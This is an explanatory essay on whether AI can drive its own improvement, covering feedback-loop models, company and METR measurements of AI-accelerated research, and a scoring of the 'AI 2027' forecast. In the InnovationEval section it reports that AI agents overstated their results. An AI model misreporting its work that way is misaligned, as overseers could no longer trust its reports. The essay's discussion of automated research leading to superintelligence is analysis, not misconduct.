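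Adding hardware can make an explosion possible when software alone falls short. If each gain in software leads to further gains 60% as large, progress from software alone dies out. But suppose the same gain also increases revenue, which pays for chips that bring further gains 50% as large. The total is then 110%, and progress accelerates. An explosion that relied on chips would be slower than one driven by software alone, because designing chips takes time and building factories to make more of them takes years.

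### Three links that can be measured

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, tries to measure the feedback that already exists. It asks when progress would be self-sustaining, meaning that AI would keep improving faster and faster even if companies added no more staff or chips. This happens if the product of three links is greater than 1:

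return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is r. The paper assumes that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so r is 1.

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Based on how scores rise with training compute, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points. The paper assumes that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds the same amount. This rate of gain is 6.5 in the formula's units.

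The effort gained from capability is how much more research a company gets done when its models improve by one ECI point, and it is the least known of the three. Studies of AI's effect on productivity seldom relate it to a measured gain in capability, and nobody knows exactly how much intelligence helps with research.

The paper therefore calculates how large this link would have to be. Since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1, each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by about 15%.

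The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The loop's strength is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or a little under 0.6 of what it needs to be.

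According to the paper, the fourfold figure is probably too high, but the gain per point has been increasing. Two of its authors wrote in a note for METR that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

They also describe ways an acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose a training run has two stages that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that stage became free, the total cost would only halve. An acceleration might also stay narrow. AI could become extremely good at making training code efficient, which a program can check, without getting much better at ordinary office work. AI research would then speed up while the rest of the economy barely changed.

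### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

The writer Ramez Naam reached a more sceptical conclusion with the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly by the standards of other technologies, but does not expect a runaway explosion soon. He adds that he could be wrong, as other forecasters who underestimated AI have been.

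This shortfall is much larger than in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose figures imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.8 times as strong. Changing the inputs can easily produce such a difference. Research needs chips as well as researchers, so making researchers four times as productive raises research effort less than fourfold. One estimate from 2024 put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only 1.6-fold.

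The estimate of how fast efficiency grows matters just as much. The table gives the strength of the loop under different assumptions, keeping the paper's figure that research effort triples each year. A loop needs a strength above 1 to sustain itself.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | AI quadruples all research effort | AI quadruples only labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
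| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2.1 | 1.18 | 0.39 |

The top two figures in the last column are 5 to 8 times too low, much as Naam says. But with Epoch AI's estimate of efficiency and the generous reading of the survey, the loop is already strong enough. That combination is probably too favourable, since Epoch's tenfold figure describes early 2026, when research effort may have been growing more than threefold a year. Still, reasonable inputs give answers that differ by a factor of nine. Readers can try other values in Paradigm's *RSI Simulator*, an interactive version of the model.

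An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If AI had made no difference for the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight, each of the last eight would have been worth about 17%. In that case, the loop would now be above the threshold on the generous reading, but still far below it if AI quadrupled only labour.

Measurements from 2026 may not apply to a company whose research is fully automated. While people still do part of the work, they limit how much a better model can help, and full automation would remove that limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a way to estimate how much a better model would help then. Older studies imply that one more ECI point is worth as much as having 15% to 30% more copies of an AI researcher. Multiplying that percentage by the share of the research budget spent on running those copies gives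 the effect on total effort.

If that share were 10%, each point would add 1.5% to 3% to research effort, and the loop would be about 5 to 10 times too weak, which is Naam's range. If full automation raised the share to 50%, the loop's strength would be between 0.5 and 1 if r is 1, and between 0.6 and 1.2 if r is 1.2. Full automation would therefore remove most of the shortfall, and could remove all of it, depending on numbers that nobody knows well. Naam's figure describes today's weak loop fairly, but it is poor evidence that a fully automated loop would also be weak.

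### Replies to Naam

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises the wider argument. On Naam's side, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the one before, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. β measures this effect, and every model described here already includes it. It rules out an explosion only if the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI research effort.

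An experiment with AI agents supports Naam more directly. METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but had almost stopped finding more once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples within its reach, and adding more robots of the same height does not help, though a taller one would. The result is therefore evidence against an explosion from more copies of one model, but not against one from models that keep getting better.

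The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. In both, he says, persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields help, and researchers can check their results. The comparison works well for making code run faster, but less well for a new training method whose value appears only at full scale, because checking it takes a great deal of compute and perhaps months.

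Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) describes METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. This estimate weakens Naam's claim, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. If each gain leads to another half as large, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2. A loop with half the strength needed to sustain itself would therefore eventually double the pace of progress and then stop adding to it.

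Researchers cannot tell a loop of that kind from a self-sustaining one without figures that only the companies have. The most useful would be the share of their research budgets spent on running AI systems that do research. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it did not say what the share was.

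## How much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research work AI does, and Anthropic let METR study private data. The easiest things to count, such as lines of code, are only loosely related to how fast AI improves. The overall pace of progress matters most and is the hardest to measure.

### Lines of code and agent-hours

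By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to figures the company released in June in *When AI builds itself*. The share was a few per cent before the company launched its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years before it began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it. It climbed faster in 2026, when Claude started to work alone for longer.

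Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought they would have taken a person four years. The company would hardly have had an engineer spend four years on this, so the fixes were worth much less than four years of work. More code also takes more reviewing, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

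OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how long agents run. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000.

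A workday of agent time measures how long agents run, regardless of how much research they get done. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure means 24.8 hours of running time for every eight human hours, including helpers that other agents start. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea counts as much as one that finds a serious bug in that time, and five agents trying the same thing count five times.

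OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments each in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. But the company had many more chips by then, so some of the increase would probably have happened without AI agents. Researchers also now post fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding help sessions because agents solve these problems instead. These changes are smaller but may be better evidence that agents save researchers time. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning, which people still do.

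### Tests with a fixed goal

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI system. The faster code must still pass the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

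Anthropic warns against reading this as a 52-fold gain in real training, because the gain depends on how slow the original code was. The comparison between models is more useful, since they all started from the same code. In one year, models made a very large improvement at a task where they can try something, time it and try again.

Another experiment gave agents more freedom. They had to find out how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The weak supervisor's own performance set the floor, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers set the ceiling. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that got the strong model to 70% would close half the gap. Two researchers closed about 23% of the actual gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing.

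The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents also worked about ten times as many hours as two people do in a week. They were much better than the researchers at raising a given score on small models, but the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so it was less useful for large models than one might expect from the 97% result.

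Choosing what to do next in research has no such score. To test models on this, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

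The researcher had chosen badly in all of these cases. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that researchers choose badly in one of every five decisions. A model whose suggestions were preferred in 64% of those cases and 20% of the rest would have had the better idea 29% of the time. It could be valuable as a second opinion, but a company that always followed its advice would do worse than one that left the decisions to people.

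### Real tasks and whole projects

OpenAI says it has met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's research agents still need a good deal of supervision. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how well agents did on tasks its researchers had given them, leaving out tasks with an unclear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the latest six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

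This fits Ramez Naam's argument in November that time horizons on real work are far shorter than those on METR's tests. METR puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week, while agents at OpenAI often needed help with an afternoon's work. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most of OpenAI's data come from earlier models. Researchers may also step in because they changed their minds or want to save time, even when the agent would have succeeded alone. And busy researchers rarely write instructions as complete as those in METR's tests.

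Naam's point is also about the level of ability, not how fast it is rising. At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, though the judge was again a copy of Claude. Agents can speed up research well before they can work alone. If a job takes a person eight hours, and an agent can do it with three corrections of ten minutes each, the person saves seven and a half hours. The saving is smaller if the person has to study the agent's work closely to find what needs correcting.

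AI agents have done worse on whole research projects. In InnovationEval, which Epoch AI published in October, agents had 3,000 GPU-hours, or about four months on one chip, to match the improvement from a method that people had invented. They achieved at most 15% of that improvement. The comparison is demanding because most human ideas fail, and the test used one that had worked. But the agents also overstated their results, so someone would have had to check each claimed improvement before building on it, which would be a lot of work for a company testing hundreds of ideas at once.

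### What people report and what trials measure

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees in its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that in February the median estimate from Anthropic's researchers for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice as much. Todd takes the increase seriously but is sceptical of the absolute numbers.

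There are good reasons to doubt claims that AI speeds up research. In a randomised trial by METR (2025), experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when allowed to use AI tools, though they thought the tools were making them faster. METR also had an agent attempt some of the same tasks alone. Its code often passed all the automated tests but was very rarely good enough to pass human review.

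That trial used the AI of early 2025, so it doesn't measure how much current tools help. It did show that developers can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down. METR's follow-up found that newer models speed developers up materially, but METR no longer trusts the method. METR (2026) reports that some developers would not submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

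Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 18.2 with AI, so AI makes the developer about 2.1 times as fast. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured speed-up is only about 1.1 times. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than the gain in its raw data.

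After its trials ran into problems, METR went back to surveys, with more careful questions. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents said AI had made them about 3 times as fast but had raised the *value* of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The gap makes sense if people use AI for many jobs that take little effort but aren't very important, like Anthropic's 800 fixes. Looking back, respondents thought that AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, around when METR's trial measured a slowdown. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about that trial.

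METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company had cited as evidence that Opus 4.6 could not yet automate research. METR considered it weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly worded. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

It isn't clear what "four times as productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets it strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and losing them but having every technical employee think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely. Anthropic itself expects the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

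### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to avoid these problems by measuring how fast Anthropic's models improve. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined private data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic paid nothing for the study but provided free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

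The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one line to the scores up to October 2025 and another to the scores since, including those of models that Anthropic has not released. The second line rises 1.9 times as fast as the first, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's scores for its earlier models may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 would be too low. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

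METR attributes perhaps 80% of the present acceleration to AI. If the pace of progress has doubled and the effects of the different causes add up, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks something other than AI probably contributed when it began in late 2025. It also says AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this may change soon.

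The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR itself cautions that messier work may not have sped up in the same way (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic's models also get nearly everything right on more and more of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to detect.

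Readers can't check the central conclusion because Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but readers have to take METR's word for the 80% figure. Much of the removed evidence could also be interpreted in several ways, and METR's team members did not entirely agree with each other.

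METR disclosed some other weaknesses. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising the redactions.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public version understated the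 acceleration.

The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly caused by AI. The company recently told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

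### How a tenfold speed-up becomes a twofold one

Overall progress may only double even with eight times the code or a 52-fold speed-up on a test, because the parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up limit the gain. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing code, and AI makes that part eight times as fast. The coding now takes half an hour and everything else still takes four hours, so the researcher finishes the day's work in four and a half hours, about 1.8 times as fast as before.

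Thomas Kwa of METR argues that Anthropic's engineers must have gained more than this. If every piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, they could at most have doubled their output of code, because the other work would then fill the whole day. They produced eight times as much, so they must have found ways to use code in place of other work. For instance, they might run two experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the value that Davidson and Houlden assumed for labour and chips, the formula is

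output = code^½ × other work^½

where the halves come from the assumption that coding used to take half the time. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. METR (2026) published the calculation, but others at METR disagree with it. It assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. If much of the new code is padding or does unimportant jobs, the gain is smaller. Were the extra code worth only half as much per line, the result would be 2.

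Two more steps separate researchers' output from AI progress, and both shrink the gain, because experiments need chips and better algorithms account for only part of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, started from METR's estimate and worked through these steps in reverse. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the private evidence.

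Suppose better algorithms and growth in training compute each normally bring half of all progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for progress to double, because ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. If labour and chips for experiments are equally important, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour, because the rate grows with the square root of labour, just as eight times the code gave only 2.8 times the output. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's figures, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the best guess to about 10.

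The table shows the calculation done forwards, once for faster coding alone and once for an AI that makes researchers ten times as fast at everything. It omits the last adjustment, which accounts for easy ideas running out.

| Speed compared with having no AI | Coding 8 times as fast | All research work 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' output | 2.8 times | 10 times |
| Improvement of algorithms | 1.7 times | 3.2 times |
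| Overall progress | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |

On these assumptions, faster coding alone would speed up AI progress by only about a third. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a similar speedup for this year, between 1.15 and 1.3 times. If METR is right that progress has doubled and that AI is the main cause, AI must also be helping a great deal with other research tasks, such as designing experiments, finding out why they failed and interpreting the results.

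Anthropic's staff informally report that the company's internal models now make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra finds the close match with the calculated figure of 10 striking. The match gives both figures some support, because they come from different kinds of evidence. But other reasonable assumptions could easily have made the calculated figure 4 or 20, and developers have badly misjudged their own productivity before.

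The assumption that labour and chips matter equally is particularly uncertain. An episode at OpenAI suggests that its researchers have more ideas than chips to test them on. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week its reinforcement-learning teams were using 59% fewer chips for Astra-class models. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. If chips are the scarcer input, even a tenfold gain in labour would not double progress, and some other cause must explain more of the speed-up.

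### A late start instead of a feedback loop?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of short posts by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, suggests that Anthropic's recent speedup may have come from starting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. The pace of progress roughly doubled when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but nearly all of that speedup was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no change until late 2025, when their progress also sped up by a factor of about two. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has sped up only once.

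This explanation fits the public data at least as well as AI assistance does, and METR partly agrees, since it thinks other causes contributed in late 2025. The explanation remains possible even if total training compute did not grow faster, because a company can gain by spending the same compute on a better method. A late start less clearly explains why Anthropic's progress was still so fast in October 2026. METR saw evidence on this point that has not been made public.

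Another possibility is that Mythos brought a jump. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of Anthropic's released models are consistent with a single step up at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. But the unreleased models continue the steeper rise, which is evidence against this. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph without the smaller Sonnet models and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well. A model much larger than its predecessors could produce such a jump, and AI assistance would then explain less of the acceleration.

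Progress over the next year should help distinguish these explanations. If a late start in reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, Anthropic's progress should continue at about its present pace, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance caused it, progress should speed up again as the models improve, unless ideas get harder to find just as quickly. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the coming year.

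Anthropic could find out sooner how much AI speeds up its research by having randomly chosen teams use early-2025 models for a month and comparing their progress with that of other teams. METR has had developers refuse to do even a single task without AI, so Anthropic might have trouble finding volunteers.

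## Two forecasts tested: "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025 two groups published opposite forecasts about AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI could automate its own development and reach superintelligence by December 2027. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI would change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Twenty months later, parts of both forecasts can be tested.

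### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, which stands for whichever AI company is in the lead. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research and uses each model to help build the next.

| Date in the scenario | What AI can do | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Write code well under careful management | 1.5 times |
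| January 2027 | Run experiments almost as well as the top experts | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Do any coding job better, faster and more cheaply than the best engineer | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research, with people helping to choose its direction | 10 times |
| August 2027 | Do all the mental work of AI research better than the best person | 25 times |
| September 2027 | The same, with 300,000 copies thinking 50 times as fast as people | 50 times |
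| December 2027 | Do every kind of mental work much better than the best person | – |

A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week, including time spent waiting for experiments, as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The scenario attributes only about half of all AI progress to better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms that improve ten times as fast make total progress only about five times as fast.

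"AI 2027" describes a speed-up in research that is small compared with the amount of labour AI adds. In its scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder in March 2027, each working at 30 times human speed. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because it is short of chips for experiments and coding is only part of research.

The forecasters dated each milestone by estimating how long people alone would take to reach it from the previous one, then adjusted for the speed-up from AI. If people would need four years and AI makes research ten times as fast, the step takes about five months. The scenario therefore fits enormous advances into the last months of 2027, and an early delay would push back every later milestone.

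The forecasters were less certain than the scenario's dates suggest. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was already 2028, and others on the team had later medians. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario as a story, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile case, in which AI progresses faster than in four out of five possible futures.

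### Four stages, each with its own limit

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a new AI method changes little until people have built products with it, learned to use them and reorganised their work. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* give an example from AI for each stage, which the table sets beside the history of electricity in factories:

| Stage | Electricity | AI | What slows it down |
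|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Understanding electromagnetism | Language models | Finding and testing ideas |
| Products | Electric motors | A code editor with built-in AI | Making a capability reliable enough to sell |
| Early adoption | Factory owners replace a steam engine with one large motor | Individuals make simple apps | Learning what the product is good for and how it fails |
| Adaptation | Owners rebuild factories around production lines | Software made to fit each user | Changing jobs, organisations and laws |

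Early electric factories gained little, because a single motor still drove every machine through the old shafts and belts. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings, new training and a different management style, and took about forty years from Edison's first power station. The last stage takes the longest, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly, because whole industries have to adapt as well as individual users.

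Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on real patients, it missed two thirds of the cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They doubt that intelligence falls on a single scale, though discussions of superintelligence often picture AI passing a mouse, an ordinary person and then Einstein on one. They also think that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but are far more powerful, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan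 and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think a future AI should be compared with people who use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that few real tasks leave much room to outperform people. Chess does, but in many others luck sets a limit that skilled people have nearly reached. Suppose an event truly has a 70% chance of happening. Forecasters often measure error as the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 70% has an average error of 0.21, the lowest possible, while one who says 65% has an average error of 0.2125. They therefore predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

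This is a good argument about elections, but luck plays no part in whether a proof is correct, and in 2026 AI settled questions that mathematicians had failed to settle for over a century. So AI could exceed human ability in mathematics by more than a reader of the essay would have guessed. AI research lies somewhere between elections and mathematics, since a program can quickly check only some of its results.

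Like Chalmers's argument, *AI 2027* does not depend on intelligence being a single quantity. All but the last of its milestones are levels of performance at particular jobs, and an AI could surpass every AI researcher while forecasting elections no better than people do.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and Todd checked the scenario's revenue forecast for 2026. The table gives their main results and some later comparisons.

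| Forecast in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| A company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
| A public model trained with 10^27 FLOP in late 2025 | By mid-2026, the largest run with a public estimate had used half as much |
| Leading company earning $18 billion a year at the end of 2025 | OpenAI, about $20 billion |
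| Leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic, about $65 billion |
| $1 trillion of AI capital spending worldwide in 2026 | Spending on chips and data centres heading for $1 trillion |
| Competitors 3 to 9 months behind the leader | The best model led by less than two months in September 2026 |
| AI still bad at unfamiliar video games in early 2026 | Below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games in May, but over 80% by December |

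In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that the measures they could score were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. At 75%, the events of one year in the scenario take 16 months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

That is a good record for a forecast many people thought absurdly fast, and Todd rates it among the most accurate. Todd's own forecasts show how unusual that accuracy was. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Experienced forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion by July. Todd may have been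 too optimistic in predicting $225 billion for the leading developers. *The Wire*, a news digest from AI Forecast Ledger (2026), cites an October report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

The record so far is a weaker test of the forecasts for 2027. The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extended existing trends, while those for 2027 depend on AI speeding up AI research, which the scenario could get wrong even if its revenue forecasts are right.

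### The forecasters change their dates

The team's forecasts have changed considerably. The team now forecasts the arrival of the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026. By August, his median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

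One of their methods is simple enough to do by hand. It uses *u*, the number of times faster a company's engineers code with AI than without it. With no help from AI, *u* is 1, so the method assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that *u* was 2, that *u* − 1 doubled every five months, and that *u* would be about 20 when coding was fully automated. Growing *u* − 1 from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest that *u* is 4 and that *u* − 1 doubles every three and a half months, which shortens the wait to nine months. Forecasts will vary when they depend on employees' estimates of their own productivity.

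In November, Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward again, mainly because of METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. They calculate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. They all expect AI better than the best human researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Lifland's median date for automating coding alone was more than two years later than this.

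That is a very large change to base mostly on one report, especially one whose best evidence is not public. Under the team's most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%. Either the model was badly wrong or the estimate is too high, and the team has mostly looked for faults in the model. If Anthropic's progress sped up because it started reinforcement learning late, the new dates are probably too early.

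They also calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up puts the world five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's own rule of thumb gives a smaller lead. If algorithms account for half of progress, a 1.7-fold speed-up overall means that algorithms are improving 2.4 times as fast as normal. In the scenario, OpenBrain passes that rate around January 2027, about two months after METR's report.

### The economy so far

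The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock-market boom. Most of the spending goes on imports, which add nothing to US output. Both estimates cover the effects of building AI, not of using it, and Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

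Effects on jobs are also small. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, though hiring had stalled. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 0.13% of US jobs. It estimates that employment in data centre construction is 319,000 jobs above trend, so building AI may have created more jobs so far than companies say AI has replaced. Losses in particular occupations can be obscured in the overall figures, and Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design and customer service.

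People have taken up AI quickly but use it for a small part of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. According to Todd, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. Adoption by firms started lower. In August 2025, 9.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services, up from 3.7% two years earlier.

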